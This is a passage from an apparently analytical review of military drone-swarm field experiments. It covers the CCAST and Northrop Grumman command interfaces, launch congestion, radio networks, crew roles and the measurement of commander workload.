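Operators have to remember gestures, unlike commands displayed in a menu. Northrop Grumman provided an interactive training module and a help page showing how to draw each symbol. Taranta and colleagues expect gestures to let operators issue commands faster because gestures involve less switching between modes, but describe this only as a potential benefit.

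RISE also showed how old the swarm's information was. Places no robot had seen were dark brown. They appeared in full color when a robot's camera covered them, then faded to magenta over twenty minutes. During a joint run with CCAST at FX-6, Northrop Grumman's swarm commander, the operator's superior, used this view to find gaps in coverage and change the plan.

An early version of the RISE team's display showed each robot as a three-dimensional model, but the team replaced the models with simpler icons. The models looked better but had no clear advantage, and they used more computing power.

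### Marking a search by touch

Both interfaces required the user to look at a display, which is a problem for a soldier on foot. At FX-3 in December 2019, a team led by Northwestern University demonstrated a tablet that users could operate partly by feel.

The tablet, made by Tanvas, varies the friction under a fingertip to give parts of its smooth screen different textures. Buildings had their own texture on the map, which was oriented to the user's body. To mark an area for the robots to search, the user double-tapped the screen, shaded the area with a finger and double-tapped again. A sound confirmed each double tap. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* that users needed to watch their surroundings, partly because drones were flying close by.

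The user did not assign robots to areas. The software treated the drawing as a map of importance, with a value of 1 for shaded places and almost 0 elsewhere. Each robot then planned its movements so that the time the whole swarm spent in a place would match the importance of that place. The software measured the mismatch with a formula:

*E* = *q* Σ Λₖ(*c*ₖ − *φ*ₖ)²

The software describes the map as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. For each pattern *k*, *φ*ₖ is its strength in the user's drawing, and *c*ₖ is its strength in a map of where the robots have spent their time. Λₖ gives broad patterns more weight than fine ones, and *q* is a constant. The smaller *E* is, the better the search matches the drawing.

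The value of *c*ₖ is an average over all the robots:

*c*ₖ = (*c*ₖ,₁ + *c*ₖ,₂ + … + *c*ₖ,ₙ) / *N*

Changing the number of robots *N* changes the average but not the drawing, so the user can give the same order to ten robots or fifty and does not have to revise it when some fail. The robots share their values of *c*ₖ by radio, but each calculates its own movements. A robot that loses contact can continue, though without knowing where the others have been.

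In simulation, Meyer and colleagues gave the same drawing to swarms of 10, 25 and 50 ground robots. All three swarms took about twenty minutes to match it, although the largest found the most tags in a related test. A CCAST aircraft could fly for at most twenty minutes on one battery, so this kind of search suited ground vehicles better.

The field demonstration was much smaller. It began with four rovers, but hardware problems left only two, which adjusted their search to new markings on the tablet. In another test, four rovers gathered around a supposed high-value target and took about 40 seconds to scatter when it became a danger. The researchers entered those changes at a command line, so only the first test used the tablet.

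*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham et al., 2020), an earlier paper from the project, describes a virtual reality simulation that the researchers used to check the whole system before trying it on hardware. The simulation tested whether a user's markings could steer a swarm of drones, not how much mental effort the tablet saves.

Meyer and colleagues cite the high cognitive load of controlling a swarm as a reason for their design, but they did not measure whether the tablet reduced it. In a related study involving some of the same researchers, *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues evaluated ways for a person to share control with a swarm. A study in virtual reality cannot establish whether the tactile tablet reduced the load on someone standing among real robots at FX-3.

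### What the headset required

CCAST's commander needed a sheltered room near the operation, with space to move and fast, reliable data links. At FX-6, the team chose a room that let in little light. The commanders preferred to stand, and one often walked around while working and had to learn to recognize when the tracking beacons were getting too far away. This arrangement would suit a command post much better than a soldier moving with a squad.

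I3 also required training. Both CCAST commanders had helped develop the system and used I3 for three to eight hours a week, so their skill is weak evidence of how quickly a newcomer could learn. Adams and colleagues suggest using the training period to identify people prone to motion sickness in virtual reality.

To reduce that risk, I3 made large changes to the view only when the commander caused them. Adams and colleagues say that many people with little or no training used I3 with virtual vehicles and suffered no ill effects. They do not report how many people took part or how long the sessions lasted, so this is weak evidence about a three-hour shift.

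At FX-3, the team discovered that cold weather made the hand controllers less responsive. The command post at FX-6 was often many degrees colder than the air outside, where the temperature fell as low as 27°F (−3°C). The commanders kept the controllers in their clothing or used hand warmers before a shift, and kept the chest tracker under their clothing. With these precautions, the controllers worked normally during the shifts.

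Other faults interrupted the commander's work:

- On 15 November 2021, an I3 hardware failure forced one commander to take over from the other a few minutes into a shift.
- On 17 November, the game engine behind I3 crashed as the commander was ordering a test flight. The commander restarted it and sent the order about a minute later.
- On 18 November, the picture began to stutter. I3 and the software recording its display were running on the same computer, and restarting the recording solved the problem.

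The joint shifts with Northrop Grumman added more data for I3 to process. In the final shift, I3 displayed the positions of Northrop Grumman's 181 vehicles in the town alongside those of CCAST's swarm. One commander said the extra data made the interface slower to respond.

Late position reports were more serious because the model could look complete but be wrong. During one period of radio trouble, the positions in I3 were at least half a minute out of date. The team kept issuing orders even though the commander knew that neither I3 nor the dispatcher had accurate information. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterward. A flat map would have had the same problem because it would have used the same reports.

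The headset also had no eye tracker, which later limited the measurement of the commander's visual workload.

### Why live video was of little use

CCAST tried live video in earlier field experiments and found it "not very useful" for the outdoor parts of the mission. The image quality was low, the radio network had limited capacity, and vehicles were often out of contact. Inside buildings, the vehicles lost contact completely, so live video was impossible.

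The tags made it easier to do without video. A robot could read a tag and send only its number and estimated position, and I3 would place the right icon in the virtual town. Outside an exercise, no tag would confirm that a figure in a doorway was hostile, so the lack of video would matter for decisions about using force.

Video feeds would demand the commander's attention even if the radios were better. Adams and colleagues expect a few feeds to be enough to increase workload. The commander would have to decide which feeds to open, work out where each camera was pointing and close the feeds afterwards, while directing the rest of the swarm.

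RISE reserved video for examining single robots. A user could select a robot from the list and draw a symbol to open its color or depth camera. Taranta and colleagues include this among the most relevant features for initially understanding a robot's condition and for diagnosing faults. The operator could also use a robot's camera to inspect an artifact more closely.

### No test against a flat map

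Adams and colleagues show that two experienced users could direct a large swarm through a headset. They report no trial in which the same commander carried out the same task with both I3 and a flat map, so their results do not show that the headset made the job easier or that the same people would have failed with a conventional display.

The joint shifts at FX-6 cannot fill this gap, because CCAST and RISE worked in different halves of the town with different robots, software and radio networks. If one team had done better, the interface would have been only one possible reason. RISE's usual display was not a flat map either, since it could show the town in three dimensions even on a laptop.

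The tablet work has a similar limitation. Meyer and colleagues used an ordinary touchscreen in their large simulations and the tactile tablet in the field, so they did not compare the two on the same task.

CCAST could have used its simulator to test I3 against a map. Trained users could have run the same mission once with each display, with the same virtual vehicles and dispatcher and with the display order varied between users. The team could then have compared how quickly users issued orders, how many artifacts they missed and how heavy they found the workload.

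## Launching the vehicles, keeping them moving and recovering them

Ordering a building survey takes seconds, but the aircraft that carry it out have to take off from a crowded stretch of road and return within 10 to 20 minutes, before their batteries run out. Shifts at FX-6 lasted 1 to 3.5 hours, and keeping a single UAV in the air for the longest shift would have required 11 to 21 batteries. The commander therefore had to launch the same aircraft repeatedly, often while others were landing.

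### Laying out the launch area

DARPA limited the launch area and the deployment time so that the teams would have to work out how to get a large swarm moving. At FX-6, CCAST had three strips on and near a road, measuring 6 by 142 meters, 10 by 52 meters and 6 by 16 meters. Power lines close to the road further restricted where the team could place UAVs.

The vehicles located themselves by GPS, which could be wrong by up to 5 meters. The software could therefore show two UAVs parked 2 meters apart as being in the same place, or on the wrong sides of each other. CCAST set a safety distance of 1 meter for each UAV and 3 meters for each UGV, which add up to a minimum of 2 meters between two UAVs, 4 between a UAV and a UGV, and 6 between two UGVs. Brown and Adams also describe a general procedure of leaving 5 meters between vehicles because of the GPS error.

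Before FX-6, the CCAST team calculated whether 240 vehicles would fit in the possible launch areas. At the minimum safety distances, the road first planned for the launch at Lewis-McChord had room for 130, and an area around a parking lot at Fort Campbell had room for 206. The strips the team used had about the same total area as the parking lot site, but a perfect 5-meter grid on them would hold 99 vehicles (58 + 33 + 8). The team put 91 there on 16 November. Adams and colleagues report 140 for the last shift, on 18 November. If the launch area had not changed, those vehicles must have stood closer together than the procedure allowed.

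Northrop Grumman's crew had about an hour to prepare each run. They placed quadcopters and rovers along the southern road and put the fixed-wing aircraft in an open area away from most people. They switched everything on for a radio check and then off again. Before the start, they powered up only the robots that the opening plan needed.

### How aircraft block one another

A UAV is blocked when its onboard computer cannot find a clear route, or when something moves into the route it is following. This happens most often just after a mass launch, when dozens of aircraft climb from neighboring spots and all need a clear route.

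A blocked UAV hovers, and after 10 seconds its computer clears the blocked status and searches for a route again. After three such restarts, the computer resets the entire planning process. The cycle continues until the computer finds a route or the battery falls to a preset level that triggers a return to the launch spot. Hovering uses more power than flying to a destination, so a UAV can exhaust its battery above the launch area without contributing to the mission.

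CCAST's commanders normally gave the vehicles time to free themselves. If a blockage persisted, the commander had three remedies:

- **Nudge** moves the vehicle a set distance before it plans again. A UAV climbs slightly.
- **Stop** ends the current tactic, so that the commander can send the vehicle somewhere else.
- **Return to launch** brings the vehicle back.

On 16 November, the commander stepped in unusually early because DARPA's invited guests were watching and the team wanted the swarm out over the town. Nudging aircraft one by one requires the individual control that group orders are supposed to avoid. A recall can cover more vehicles. On 17 November, for example, when Solos began falling out of the sky in strong wind, the commander tried to recall every aircraft of that model.

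### Testing launch plans in simulation

Brown and Adams used CCAST's simulator to find out how the team could reduce these jams. In each run, 60 UAVs had to survey 12 buildings, with five aircraft at each. No commander intervened. The researchers varied four things:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance between UAVs | 2, 3, 4 or 5 meters |
| Launch waves | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with 90 seconds between waves |
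| Targets | Two sets of buildings at Lewis-McChord, one at Fort Campbell |
| Layout | Two long rows at Lewis-McChord; a square or hexagonal pattern at Fort Campbell |

Each combination ran 20 times, for 800 runs per town. The first wave went to the most distant buildings and later waves to nearer ones, which gave the early aircraft time to clear the launch area.

The hexagonal pattern was an attempt to save space. Every other row shifts sideways by half the distance between UAVs, so the rows can be about 87% (√3/2) of that distance apart without bringing any two aircraft too close together.

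Brown and Adams measured both the number of blockages and the total time that UAVs spent blocked. The number turned out to be misleading. At Fort Campbell, it was lowest with the aircraft only 2 meters apart, even though they spent more time blocked at that spacing than at 4 or 5 meters. A UAV stuck above the launch area for ten minutes adds one long blockage, while a UAV that gets away may run into several short ones across the town. The total time is therefore the better guide to how badly congestion delayed the swarm:

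| Targets | Effect of more waves on time blocked | Effect of spacing on time blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis-McChord, first set | Shortest with two waves | Shortest at 5 meters |
| Lewis-McChord, second set | Fell up to three waves, then leveled off | Shorter at 4 and 5 meters than at 2 and 3 |
| Fort Campbell | Fell up to three waves, then rose | Shorter at 4 and 5 meters than at 2 and 3 |

The hexagonal layout took up less ground but produced more blockages and longer delays than the square one.

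Splitting the launch into two or three waves helps because fewer aircraft share the same airspace at once, but each additional wave delays the last departure. With six waves, the last aircraft leave 7.5 minutes after the first, and by then some of the early ones may be returning.

The choice of launch plan could make a large difference. For the first set of buildings at Lewis-McChord, the best plan used two waves and 5-meter spacing, and no new blockages appeared after the sixth minute. With a single wave and 2-meter spacing, new blockages kept appearing for 18 minutes. At Fort Campbell, the plans that Brown and Adams single out as best and worst both used four waves, but the best had a square layout with 5-meter spacing and the worst had a hexagonal layout with 2-meter spacing. Launching in waves therefore could not make up for a cramped launch area.

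The effect of extra waves also depended on the choice of targets. It differed between the two sets of buildings at Lewis-McChord, even though they were similarly spread out. Brown and Adams suspect that small differences, such as having two targets on opposite sides of the street at one end of the launch area, created bottlenecks. A team would therefore have to test each new mission plan instead of relying on a fixed number of waves. Brown and Adams suggest having the dispatcher give each UAV a random delay before takeoff, but they did not test this.

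### Blockages measured at Fort Campbell

Brown and Adams compared the first hour of the 16 November shift with 20 simulated runs of the same mission plan. CCAST's network had no outages during that shift, so the field records were consistent.

| Measure | Field | Simulation average |
|---|---|---|
| New blockages at the start of the plan | 31 | 38 |
| Blockages of up to about 30 seconds | 195 | 203 |
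| Blockages of about 30 seconds to one minute | 46 | 17 |

Very few blockages lasted more than a minute in either the simulator or the field. The simulator predicted the number of short blockages well, but there were nearly three times as many longer ones in the field as it predicted.

The timing of new blockages also matched fairly well between the field and the simulation, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for durations was 0.996, but it appears to compare the number of blockages in each band of duration. Almost all blockages were short in both cases, so a near-perfect correlation would be easy to obtain this way.

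In both the field and the simulation, minutes with more orders tended to have more new blockages (a correlation of about 0.45), as one would expect if each volley adds traffic. A commander who launches more aircraft to make up for lost time can therefore add to the congestion.

The comparison covers a single shift, and the simulation left out the enemy and the commander's improvised orders. The earlier runs all used 60 UAVs, so they do not show how quickly delays would grow in a swarm of 250. Brown and Adams cite a 2002 model by Lerman and Galstyan that gives reason for caution. In the model, adding robots to a group raises its total performance but lowers each robot's. Beyond a certain size, the robots interfere with one another so much that the total falls too.

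### Returning for batteries

A CCAST UAV turns back by itself when its battery reaches a preset level, so the commander does not have to recall it. But the commander may have to issue a new order to finish the UAV's task if it has not passed that task to a replacement.

Sending each UAV back to its own launch spot let the staff who changed batteries reach it and helped the team collect all its vehicles in the time allowed at the end of a shift. However, returning aircraft entered the same airspace as new launches. In the simulations for Fort Campbell, new blockages increased again between the 14th and 19th minutes as UAVs came back. Aircraft could wait in a holding pattern, but they would then need to keep more power in reserve and would have less time for the mission.

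Northrop Grumman kept spare vehicles on standby while its crew repaired damaged ones on site. Taranta and colleagues report that the team could operate throughout each 3.5-hour run.

The team also tried automating the work with the Hive, a trailer from Sentien Robotics. A mechanism inside moves a drone from its charging bay to one of two launch pads on the roof. After the flight, the drone lands on a pad, mechanical arms turn it to the right position, and the mechanism returns it to a bay to recharge. Launching forty drones would take twenty launches from each pad, so the Hive is better suited to keeping a few aircraft in the air continuously than to sending up a whole swarm at once.

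### Why neutralized vehicles create waves of work

Because the mobile medic revived neutralized UAVs in batches, one round could return a large part of the swarm to the commander at once. The crew changed batteries at about the same time. On 16 November, this produced a cycle:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The commander launches the first volley |
| About 10:15 | The medic revives neutralized UAVs and the crew changes batteries |
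| 10:17–10:35 | The commander prepares and sends new orders, ending with one intended for nearly sixty vehicles |
| 10:43–10:46 | The commander works out how many vehicles are active, how many are neutralized and how many UAVs need batteries |
| About 10:50 | The medic and crew make another round |
| 10:54 | The commander launches the second phase of the plan, then sends out UAVs in groups of seven |

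The cycle began with the decision to launch everything together. Aircraft that take off together reach the enemy at about the same time and run low on power at about the same time. Once they are ready again, the commander has to find work for all of them, and another mass launch restarts the cycle.

Ground vehicles returned more gradually when they could drive to a medic in the town. A revived vehicle could resume its old tactic or take a new one.

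Part of this pattern came from the rules of the exercise, which let a medic revive drones that had been counted as destroyed. In combat those drones would be lost, so the commander would have fewer aircraft to relaunch. The survivors would still return in groups for battery changes.

### Two radio networks

CCAST's central base station used LTE, a mobile phone technology. The dispatcher received the vehicles' positions over the LTE network and passed them on to the commander and the rest of the swarm.

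Even two UAVs side by side between buildings could not exchange positions unless both had a clear line of sight to the base station. Taranta and colleagues note that the CCAST team had identified this as a major concern because it increased the risk of collision.

After a network restart, the crew had to restart every vehicle and the dispatcher, and usually I3 as well. The network worked without interruption on 16 November but failed repeatedly over the next two days. At about 14:35 on 18 November, CCAST's two commanders, who were sharing control of the swarm, lost contact with their vehicles. The crew restarted the vehicles at 14:42 and twice more by 15:05. The commanders continued with virtual vehicles, but had to avoid giving orders to real ones that had regained contact.

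Northrop Grumman started with Wi-Fi, which also depended on fixed access points. Before a mission, the team had to survey the site, decide where to put each access point and supply each one with power and a data link. A military unit could hardly do this in a town it had not yet entered. Even with careful planning, the concrete buildings left large dead zones.

With additional funding, the team bought Rajant mesh radios, which let its robots relay messages for one another. At FX-3, Soar Technology's software automatically stationed robots inside large buildings to relay data out.

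The mesh created a new problem because all the radios shared the same frequencies. The team used the standard messaging system of ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. With more than a few tens of robots, so many radios transmitted at once that messages were lost. Resending them added traffic until the network was practically unusable.

The messaging system's supplier could not solve the problem, so Northrop Grumman wrote a replacement. It reduced traffic in two ways:

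- A robot sends one message to a whole group instead of a separate copy to each of more than 200 recipients.
- Robots do not resend unimportant messages. Important ones carry a sequence number, so a recipient that notices a gap can ask for the missing message.

RISE ran 174 vehicles at once on a mesh, so a mesh can serve a large swarm. It is unclear whether a mesh would have prevented CCAST's failures, because neither team tried both networks with the same vehicles. The mesh removed the dependence on a central radio but not on PyC2.

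### Recognizing a fault on the display

CCAST's commander had to diagnose most problems from symbols and sounds in the virtual town:

| Fault | What the commander notices | What the commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked UAV | Its symbol stays in one place instead of moving toward the target | Wait, nudge it, stop its tactic or recall it |
| Low battery | The battery bar shrinks and the UAV turns back | Send a replacement, or relaunch it with a new battery |
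| Neutralized UAV | Its symbol changes, with a sound and a written notice | Use other aircraft until the medic has revived it |
| Neutralized UGV | The same signs, after which it drives to a medic or the launch area | Look for a medic in the town, or use another vehicle |
| Failed tactic | A spoken warning | Try again with other vehicles or a different target |
| Lost connection | The vehicle's symbol and the main display show that its reports have stopped | Wait for contact to return, or have the team check the network |

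It was not always obvious why a UAV was flying home. It might have finished its task, run low on power or been neutralized. Seven minutes into the 16 November shift, the commander was trying to work out which returning vehicles had completed their tactics and which had been neutralized, while checking on others still blocked above the launch area.

RISE's operator had a list of robots' names, colored by status. Green meant idle, blue meant busy and red meant that someone had disabled the robot manually. Orange meant either that the robot was neutralized or that the interface had received no message from it for seven seconds. The operator could draw an "h" on a robot's entry to see the condition of its components, but if the robot was out of contact, that information could be no newer than its last message.

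## The people working around the commander

In both teams, one person usually gave the swarm its orders, while others decided what it should do, changed the robots' batteries, looked after the network and watched for danger in the field. When a robot stopped reporting, RISE's operator could pass the problem to the team's swarm health engineer.

### Northrop Grumman's five roles

Taranta and colleagues explain that the RISE team organized itself into five roles over the course of the field experiments:

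| Role | Work | People at FX-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets the objectives, turns them into a mission plan and changes the plan as events unfold | 1 |
| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into tactics, orders the swarm, reports what it finds and recommends tactics | 1 |
| Swarm health engineer | Monitors the network and individual robots, and fixes faults remotely | 1 |
| Field operations officer | Manages launches, recovery, repairs, field staff and safety | 1 |
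| Field support | Place the vehicles, recover them and prepare them for reuse | 8–9 |

An engineer from Rajant, which supplied the mesh radios, helped with the network. That makes 13 or 14 people for a swarm of up to 174 vehicles.

According to Taranta and colleagues, each role also carried as much responsibility as one person could handle without being overloaded. This is a judgment from experience, since they report no workload measurements. The four people in single-person roles at FX-6 were all experts on RISE, and all but the health engineer had worked at earlier field experiments. A newly trained crew might have to divide the work among more people.

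Northrop Grumman's swarm commander watched the mission on a separate laptop, decided what to do next and told the operator, who gave the swarm its orders. Both worked with the health engineer on the roof of a building at the southern end of town. Before each run, the commander briefed the organizers and guests while the operator entered the opening plan. Taranta and colleagues compare the commander's use of the display to that of a platoon or company leader. They expect the operator's job to fit several existing military specialties, including that of single-UAV operator.

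This division resembles the pairing that Chung wanted, with an operator working alongside a commander. It also relieved the operator of some work that group orders could not remove. If a robot needed individual commands or had an unexplained fault, the operator could ask the health engineer to handle that robot.

### CCAST's crew

Adams and colleagues describe CCAST's swarm commander as the only human responsible for deploying the swarm. Brown and Adams also write that a single human deployed and managed it, but they add in a footnote that CCAST staff changed the UAV batteries by hand. "Single human" therefore meant the person giving orders through I3 and excluded the rest of the crew.

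Several other people worked during a CCAST shift:

- One team member ran the dispatcher from another part of the command post, too far away to speak to the commander directly.
- Another told the commander which mission plan or tactic to issue, for example a survey of a particular building in the northwest corner.
- Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field.
- A vehicle crew changed batteries and looked after the hardware.
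- The mobile medic walked through the launch area to revive neutralized UAVs.
- The experimenter who measured the commander's workload also relayed radio messages to and from the commander.

Adams and colleagues do not give the size of this crew. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says her university's work on the project ranged from basic research to charging batteries and setting out vehicles. She also describes students covering robots with a tarp, pulling them off the field when it rained and rewriting code on the spot.

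The off-shift commander often helped set out the vehicles too. At FX-6, the team was based in a large tent without heating or drinkable running water. It spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and often worked in the evening as well. The commanders' fatigue therefore came partly from work outside their shifts.

It is less clear how much CCAST's commander decided alone. In the interview, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and adjusts it to the weather, the teammates on the field and the defense. Adams and colleagues also say the commander judged when to begin a new phase and how to respond to new information. But they also mention the teammate who designated plans and tactics, and they do not report how often the commander and the teammate each made those choices. That teammate did at least part of the job that Northrop Grumman gave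 its swarm commander.

### Which jobs would remain outside an exercise

Neither team sorts its whole staff by the reason for each job, but their descriptions suggest three groups:

| Main reason for the job | Northrop Grumman | CCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and safety | Safety spotters; part of the field operations officer's job | Safety spotters, mobile medic, experimenter |
| Immature hardware | Most field support; part of the health engineer's job; network engineer | Battery and vehicle crew; part of the work at the dispatcher |
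| Needed by any user | Swarm commander, swarm operator, some technical and field support | Teammate who chose plans and tactics, swarm commander, some technical and field support |

Most of the jobs in the first group would not be needed outside the exercise. The mobile medic, for example, was needed only because of the exercise's rules. An operational unit would not need an experimenter either, although someone else might have to take over the radio messages. Safety staff might still be needed, because soldiers or civilians could be near the aircraft.

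Taranta and colleagues attribute the field operations officer's role to the logistics of the field experiments, the limits of the hardware, such as its short battery life, and the safety rules for testing so many robots. They expect the need for field support to decrease as the technology matures. One of their experiments at FX-6 was a step toward this, since the Hive trailer could store, launch and recharge drones without a person handling them. CCAST's software could already send a replacement for a UAV with a low battery, but a person still had to change the battery.

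The same team's experience suggests that some of this work will remain. Motors and sensors broke during the experiments. Robots of the same model did not always behave alike, and each flight controller needed its own calibration, which was quick for one robot but laborious for a whole fleet. Automated tools could update the main software on 50 robots in 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, updating all 274 in six batches would take 30 to 90 minutes. Updating the flight controllers' built-in software and calibrating them remained a problem throughout the program. Better robots would need less repair but might cost more.

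Even with perfect hardware, someone would still have to decide what the swarm is for. One person could make those decisions and also give the orders, but neither team measured how much work doing both at once would add.

### Talking with the rest of the team

The people around CCAST's commander saved the commander a lot of physical and technical work, but they also had to talk with the commander. The commander told them what the swarm was doing, repeated instructions to confirm them, and checked that everyone in the launch area was at a safe distance before sending out vehicles.

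After FX-6, Adams and colleagues asked the two commanders what had increased their workload, and both mentioned communication with teammates. One found it hardest when a teammate was "rapidly switching between asking for info vs. asking for new tasking". The other did not think it added much workload, except for the effort of working out what someone outside the headset wanted and then turning back to the virtual town. The commanders also divided 100 points among the five kinds of demand according to their effect on overall workload. One gave speech 20 points and the other gave it 15.

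The shift from 12:00 to 14:00 on 17 November shows how these conversations arose. At 12:57, the commander had loaded a plan for virtual vehicles but waited to issue it until teammates confirmed that it would not launch the real ones. At about 13:35, Solos were falling in the wind and teammates were urging the commander to bring them back, but the commander could not do so until I3 was receiving position reports again. Near the end of the shift, several UGVs did not respond as expected, and the commander had to check what each was doing while giving information to the team leader and taking instructions. Adams and colleagues attribute a short overload at 13:46 to these combined demands.

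The need to protect safety staff could also make it harder for the commander to give orders. In an early shift with a mixture of real and virtual vehicles, the dispatcher was assigning both kinds to new tactics. A teammate told the commander to launch only virtual quadcopters, so the commander lost the automatic selection that made large groups manageable and had to pick the quadcopters one by one. The commander knew that "a mistake there would be potentially dangerous to the safety spotter crew".

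RISE's commander, operator and health engineer worked on the same rooftop, so nobody had to relay messages between them. Their discussions would still have taken some of the operator's attention, but Taranta and colleagues do not estimate how much.

### Two commanders share the swarm

On the afternoon of 18 November 2021, CCAST tried dividing the commander's job. DARPA wanted to deploy its largest swarm yet and had both teams operate in the town at once. CCAST set out 140 real vehicles (110 UAVs and 30 UGVs) and later added about 50 virtual ones.

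CCAST was responsible for the southern half of the town. Its two commanders split that half at the command post, with one taking the west and the other the east. The eastern commander also ran the mission plan. Their I3 stations were on opposite sides of a room, so they could talk directly, but neither could see the other's orders until they had been sent and assigned to vehicles.

The shift was scheduled for 13:30 to 15:30 but started half an hour late. The experimenter measured only the western commander. The workload estimate in the table comes mainly from body sensors and a model, and a value of 60 or more counts as overload. The commander's self-rating is converted to a 100-point scale.

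| Time | Situation | Estimate | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The eastern commander loads the mission plan | 34 | 40 |
| 14:10 | Both commanders are issuing their own tactics | 52 | 38 |
| 14:20 | The western commander waits while the eastern one reloads the plan | 36 | 44 |
| 14:30 | The western commander is waiting again | 35 | 46 |
| 14:40 | The commanders have no contact with their vehicles | 34 | 19 |
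| 14:50 | The team adds virtual vehicles, which the commanders select individually | 52 | 35 |
| 15:00 | The western commander deals with a stuttering display | 44 | 55 |
| 15:10 | Both commanders are ordering virtual vehicles | 49 | 37 |
| 15:20 | Both are ordering real vehicles again | 37 | 47 |
| 15:25 | Both are working on the eastern side | 49 | 49 |

The plan's first signal was meant to spread the ground vehicles around CCAST's half of the town, but the commanders began stopping those tactics and replacing them with their own. They then ordered UAVs to launch, but some did not. The western commander's estimated workload stayed high until 14:19 while the team tried to find out why.

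After the network failed, both commanders found it stressful to pick out virtual vehicles without accidentally giving tasks to real ones. Seven of the western commander's ten stress ratings during the shift were above 50, but only one of those seven came while the commanders were using virtual vehicles.

When they returned to real vehicles at about 15:17, the eastern commander tried to send five UAVs to neutralize a fortified artifact that required several vehicles at once, but only one took off. Meanwhile, the western commander sent a large group to survey a building nearby. In the last few minutes, both commanders were issuing orders for the eastern side and had to coordinate by voice, and the western commander's estimated workload rose.

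By the end, the two commanders had deployed 110 different vehicles. Adams and colleagues do not say how many of these were real.

### Why the commanders disagreed about sharing

The western commander said afterward that sharing command had lowered their workload because "I trusted the co-commander to see to their area of responsibility." The eastern commander felt a higher workload than usual. There was more talk in the room, and they had to warn the western commander about possible conflicts and work out which of them had caused an event near the boundary.

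Both accounts could be right, because the commanders had unequal jobs. The eastern commander was responsible for the mission plan as well as half the area. The western commander sometimes had nothing to do until the eastern commander had issued the plan.

Dividing the town between CCAST's two commanders worked well as long as each stayed on one side. When the fortified artifact brought them into the same area, they had to start coordinating. A similar boundary between CCAST and Northrop Grumman caused little trouble, and the eastern commander recalled largely ignoring the other team during an earlier joint shift. Adams and colleagues suspect that mixing the two teams' vehicles in the same area would have increased the commanders' workload.

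The measurements only partly support the western commander's account. The commander's estimated workload in the two-commander shift averaged 42 or 43, depending on which of two figures in the paper is correct, and never reached the overload threshold. Adams and colleagues call this the lowest average of that commander's shifts in the town, but they report a slightly lower one, 41.7, for the previous afternoon, when the same commander worked alone with only 31 vehicles and again had no overload. The commander's self-ratings for the two-commander shift averaged 37.5, slightly higher than in any of that commander's other three shifts in the town.

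The sensors were also poorly suited to detecting the workload that coordination added. The microphone recorded only two minutes of speech, so the researchers used an average value from an existing model instead. The noise meter produced no usable readings during this shift, so they substituted values based on other shifts. Extra conversation therefore could not directly raise the speech or auditory part of the workload estimate. The researchers had no measurements at all for the eastern commander, who complained about the conversation.

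CCAST's logs are not enough to determine how the commanders divided the work. They did not record which commander issued each tactic, because the team had not designed the system for two commanders. Tactics from the mission plan were missing, the count of active vehicles was unreliable, and the count of vehicles with tasks only went up, even when tasks should have ended. It is therefore impossible to tell whether sharing the work reduced the total or moved some of it from the western commander to the eastern one.

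## Measuring the commander's workload

*Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) defines workload as the ratio of the resources a task demands to the resources a person has available. A person is overloaded when the task demands more than they have, and underloaded when it demands far less. Performance can suffer in both cases.

Adams and colleagues point out, however, that people can sometimes take on more work without performing worse. This depends largely on whether their tasks compete for the same resource, as when someone must watch two displays at once. An overload reading at FX-6 therefore indicated risk but did not prove that the commander was failing.

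### Five kinds of demand

Many researchers measure only cognitive workload and treat it as total workload. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose a person is relaying critical information by voice while an alarm sounds. A system that tracks only cognitive workload might automate one of the person's tasks, which would not resolve the conflict between speaking and listening. If the system could tell that speech and hearing were the problem, it could replace the alarm with a light.

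Adams's group therefore estimates five components separately and adds them up. At FX-6, the researchers had sensors for four of them:

| Component | Example for CCAST's commander | Measurements used |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Working out why aircraft are not launching | Heart rate, variation between heartbeats, changes in noise level |
| Visual | Following vehicles in the virtual town | None |
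| Auditory | Listening to teammates and alerts | Changes in noise level |
| Speech | Reporting what the swarm is doing | Speaking rate, loudness, pitch, presence of a voice |
| Physical | Standing, walking and moving the controllers | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture |

Only talking aloud counts as speech workload. Listening to someone else is auditory, and silent reasoning is cognitive.

The scheme goes back to 1984, when McCracken and Aldrich divided workload into visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor components. Mitchell later separated speech from other movement. *Comprehensive Modeling and Evaluation of Workload in Driving Simulation* (Aygun and Scheutz, 2026) provides some outside support for dividing workload this way. In a driving simulator, drivers' pupils widened as the workload calculated from the original four components increased, especially during hard braking and conversation.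 The study did not test the algorithm that Adams's group used at FX-6.

### From the chest strap to an estimate

Before a shift, the commander put on a headset microphone and a BioHarness chest strap, which went under their clothing. A noise meter stood on the table. The experimenter had the commander speak a test sentence and checked the position of the strap. A badly placed strap gave heart rates of 50 or less when about 80 was normal. The sensors were made for indoor use, and the group had never used them outside a laboratory.

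The algorithm then worked as follows:

1. It divided each stream of measurements into windows of 30 seconds.
2. For each window, it calculated four features: the mean, the variance, the slope over the whole window and the average change from one second to the next. The last two show whether a measurement is rising or falling.
3. A separate neural network for each measured component turned the features into a workload value. A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to convert a set of inputs into an output.
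4. The algorithm added the component values, filled in any that were missing and converted the total to a scale of 0 to 100.
5. It classified the result as underload at 25 or below, overload at 60 or above, and normal load in between.

The cognitive, auditory and physical networks produced a value every five seconds. The speech network produced one every second, and the researchers converted its values to the same five-second intervals.

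Each estimate covers a 30-second window, and a new one is made every 5 seconds, so successive estimates share 25 seconds of data. The twelve estimates made each minute are therefore not independent. A burst of effort lasting a few seconds is also averaged with the calmer seconds around it.

### Calculating the score

Adams and colleagues used this formula for the overall estimate:

estimate = 100 × (*M* + *F*) / 70.4

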